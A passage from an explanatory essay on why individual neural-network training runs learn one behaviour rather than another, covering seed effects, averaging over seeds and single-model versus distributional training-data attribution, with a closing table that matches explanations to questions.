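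A finding like this lets us say that the run learned A because it had the feature. "Happened to" then applies to an earlier point, because the run happened to have the feature. The finding doesn't explain why 75 runs learned A without the feature.

Researchers have carried out similar interventions during training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a study of language models that suddenly develop an internal representation of syntax shortly before their grasp of grammar improves. The researchers changed when the representation appeared and confirmed that it led to the improvement. As a warning, Biderman and colleagues also discuss neurons that respond to a single category of input. These once seemed promising for understanding how networks work, but they turned out to harm performance, and later work explained them as a leftover from early training. Finding a conspicuous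 feature in seed 17's network would therefore not be enough to explain how that network works.

### What researchers choose to average over

Biderman and colleagues want researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour, as well as why the finished model gives a certain output. They argue that scientists in every field have to decide what to explain and what to treat as noise. Researchers who study a phenomenon across many seeds have already made that decision, often without noticing, by treating the details of each seed as "noise to be averaged over".

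Averaging over seeds is sometimes the right choice. Biderman and colleagues report research in which a mechanism stayed the same across model sizes and stages of training while the neurons that carried it out kept changing. In such a case, "neuron 347 in layer 8" is the wrong level of description, and averaging removes only irrelevant detail. But they also point to runs that fall into separate clusters with different mechanisms, and averaging over those runs produces a description that may fit none of the networks. For R, the team needs an average over seeds to explain the 30%, but that average removes the differences that could explain why seed 17's run learned A rather than B.

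The same choice arises in data attribution, the attempt to identify the training examples responsible for something a model does. Examples seen late in training tend to have more influence, so an example's importance depends on whether we keep the original order. Biderman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of methods, which they complain researchers commonly confuse. One kind estimates the influence an example would have if we reshuffled the data and trained again. The other holds the actual run fixed and estimates each example's influence on the particular model it produced.

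*MAGIC* (2025) makes the same distinction and notes that the usual methods predict how a new model would behave on average over the randomness of training. They can be used to study a training procedure but not an individual model. The paper instead proposes single-model attribution, which holds the randomness fixed so that the model's outputs vary only with the training data. Averaging the results over many seeds recovers the usual kind of attribution.

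The two kinds of answer can look contradictory. Suppose the team removes one example from R's training data and repeats all 1,000 runs. Forty runs that used to learn A, including seed 17's, now learn B, and forty others switch from B to A, so the rate is still 30%. The example made no difference to how often R leads to A, yet seed 17's run would not have learned A without it.

Averages can hide changes in another way. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models, and ask how removing an example would change the whole distribution. If D is the training data, z the example, and m something we measure in the trained model, they define the example's influence as:

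influence of z = difference between the distribution of m with D and the distribution of m with D minus z

The difference can be measured by the mean, the variance, or how far the values of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. Mlodozeniec and colleagues fitted small networks to points on a graph and found that a point's influence depended on the measure. Removing one point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another barely moved the average but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. They found similar examples among images of handwritten digits, and retraining without them confirmed the predicted effects.

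When A and B are the only outcomes, the share of A determines the whole distribution, so this approach adds nothing to asking how the 30% would change. It matters when researchers use a graded measure. In the bracket task, 100 networks that each label half of the test strings true have the same average as 50 that label them all true and 50 that label them all false. A training example that turned the first situation into the second would have changed what the networks learn without changing the average.

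To avoid retraining for every example, Mlodozeniec and colleagues follow each run's path and calculate how its final weights would change if the example counted slightly less. Repeating this for many runs gives an estimate of the new distribution. The method extrapolates from a small change, so it should work best when removing the example changes each run only a little. It may miss a run that switches from A to B, and for those cases the team would still have to retrain. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest using such methods to find examples whose removal would make training more repeatable. For R, these could be the examples that leave open whether a run learns A or B.

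### Which answers fit which questions

The table applies to the run of R with seed 17 in deterministic mode, assuming that nobody selected the seed for its result and that the starting feature exists.

| Proposed explanation | Why did this run learn A? | Why A rather than B? | Why do about 30% of R's runs learn A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A had a chance of about 0.3 | Weak: it shows that such runs often end differently, but names no cause | No: B was likelier, and the chance would have been the same before either result | Weak: it nearly repeats the rate |
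| A small change would have given B | Weak: it shows that the path was precarious, if the nudged copies confirm it | No: it doesn't identify what decided the result | No: it concerns a single run |
| The recipe didn't favour A | No: it names nothing that led to A | Only as a warning: the recipe alone can't supply the answer | No: the rate depends on the recipe |
| Nobody selected for A | Only negatively: it rules out a search for a seed that leads to A | No: seed 17 leads to A whatever the reason for choosing it | In part: it rules out a biased sample |
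| The seed was 17 | Yes, but poor: it is a real cause, but a fragile one | Yes, but poor: seed 18 would have given B, but we don't learn why | No: one seed changes the count by at most one |
| Weight decay was on | Only if seed 17 leads to B without it | Not if the contrast is with the 700 runs that learned B, which also had it | In part: the rate is 5% without it |
| Part of A was ahead at the start | Yes, if removing it gives B and the control changes don't | Yes, on the same condition: 675 of the 700 runs that learned B lacked it | In part: a quarter of runs have it, and 90% of those learn A |
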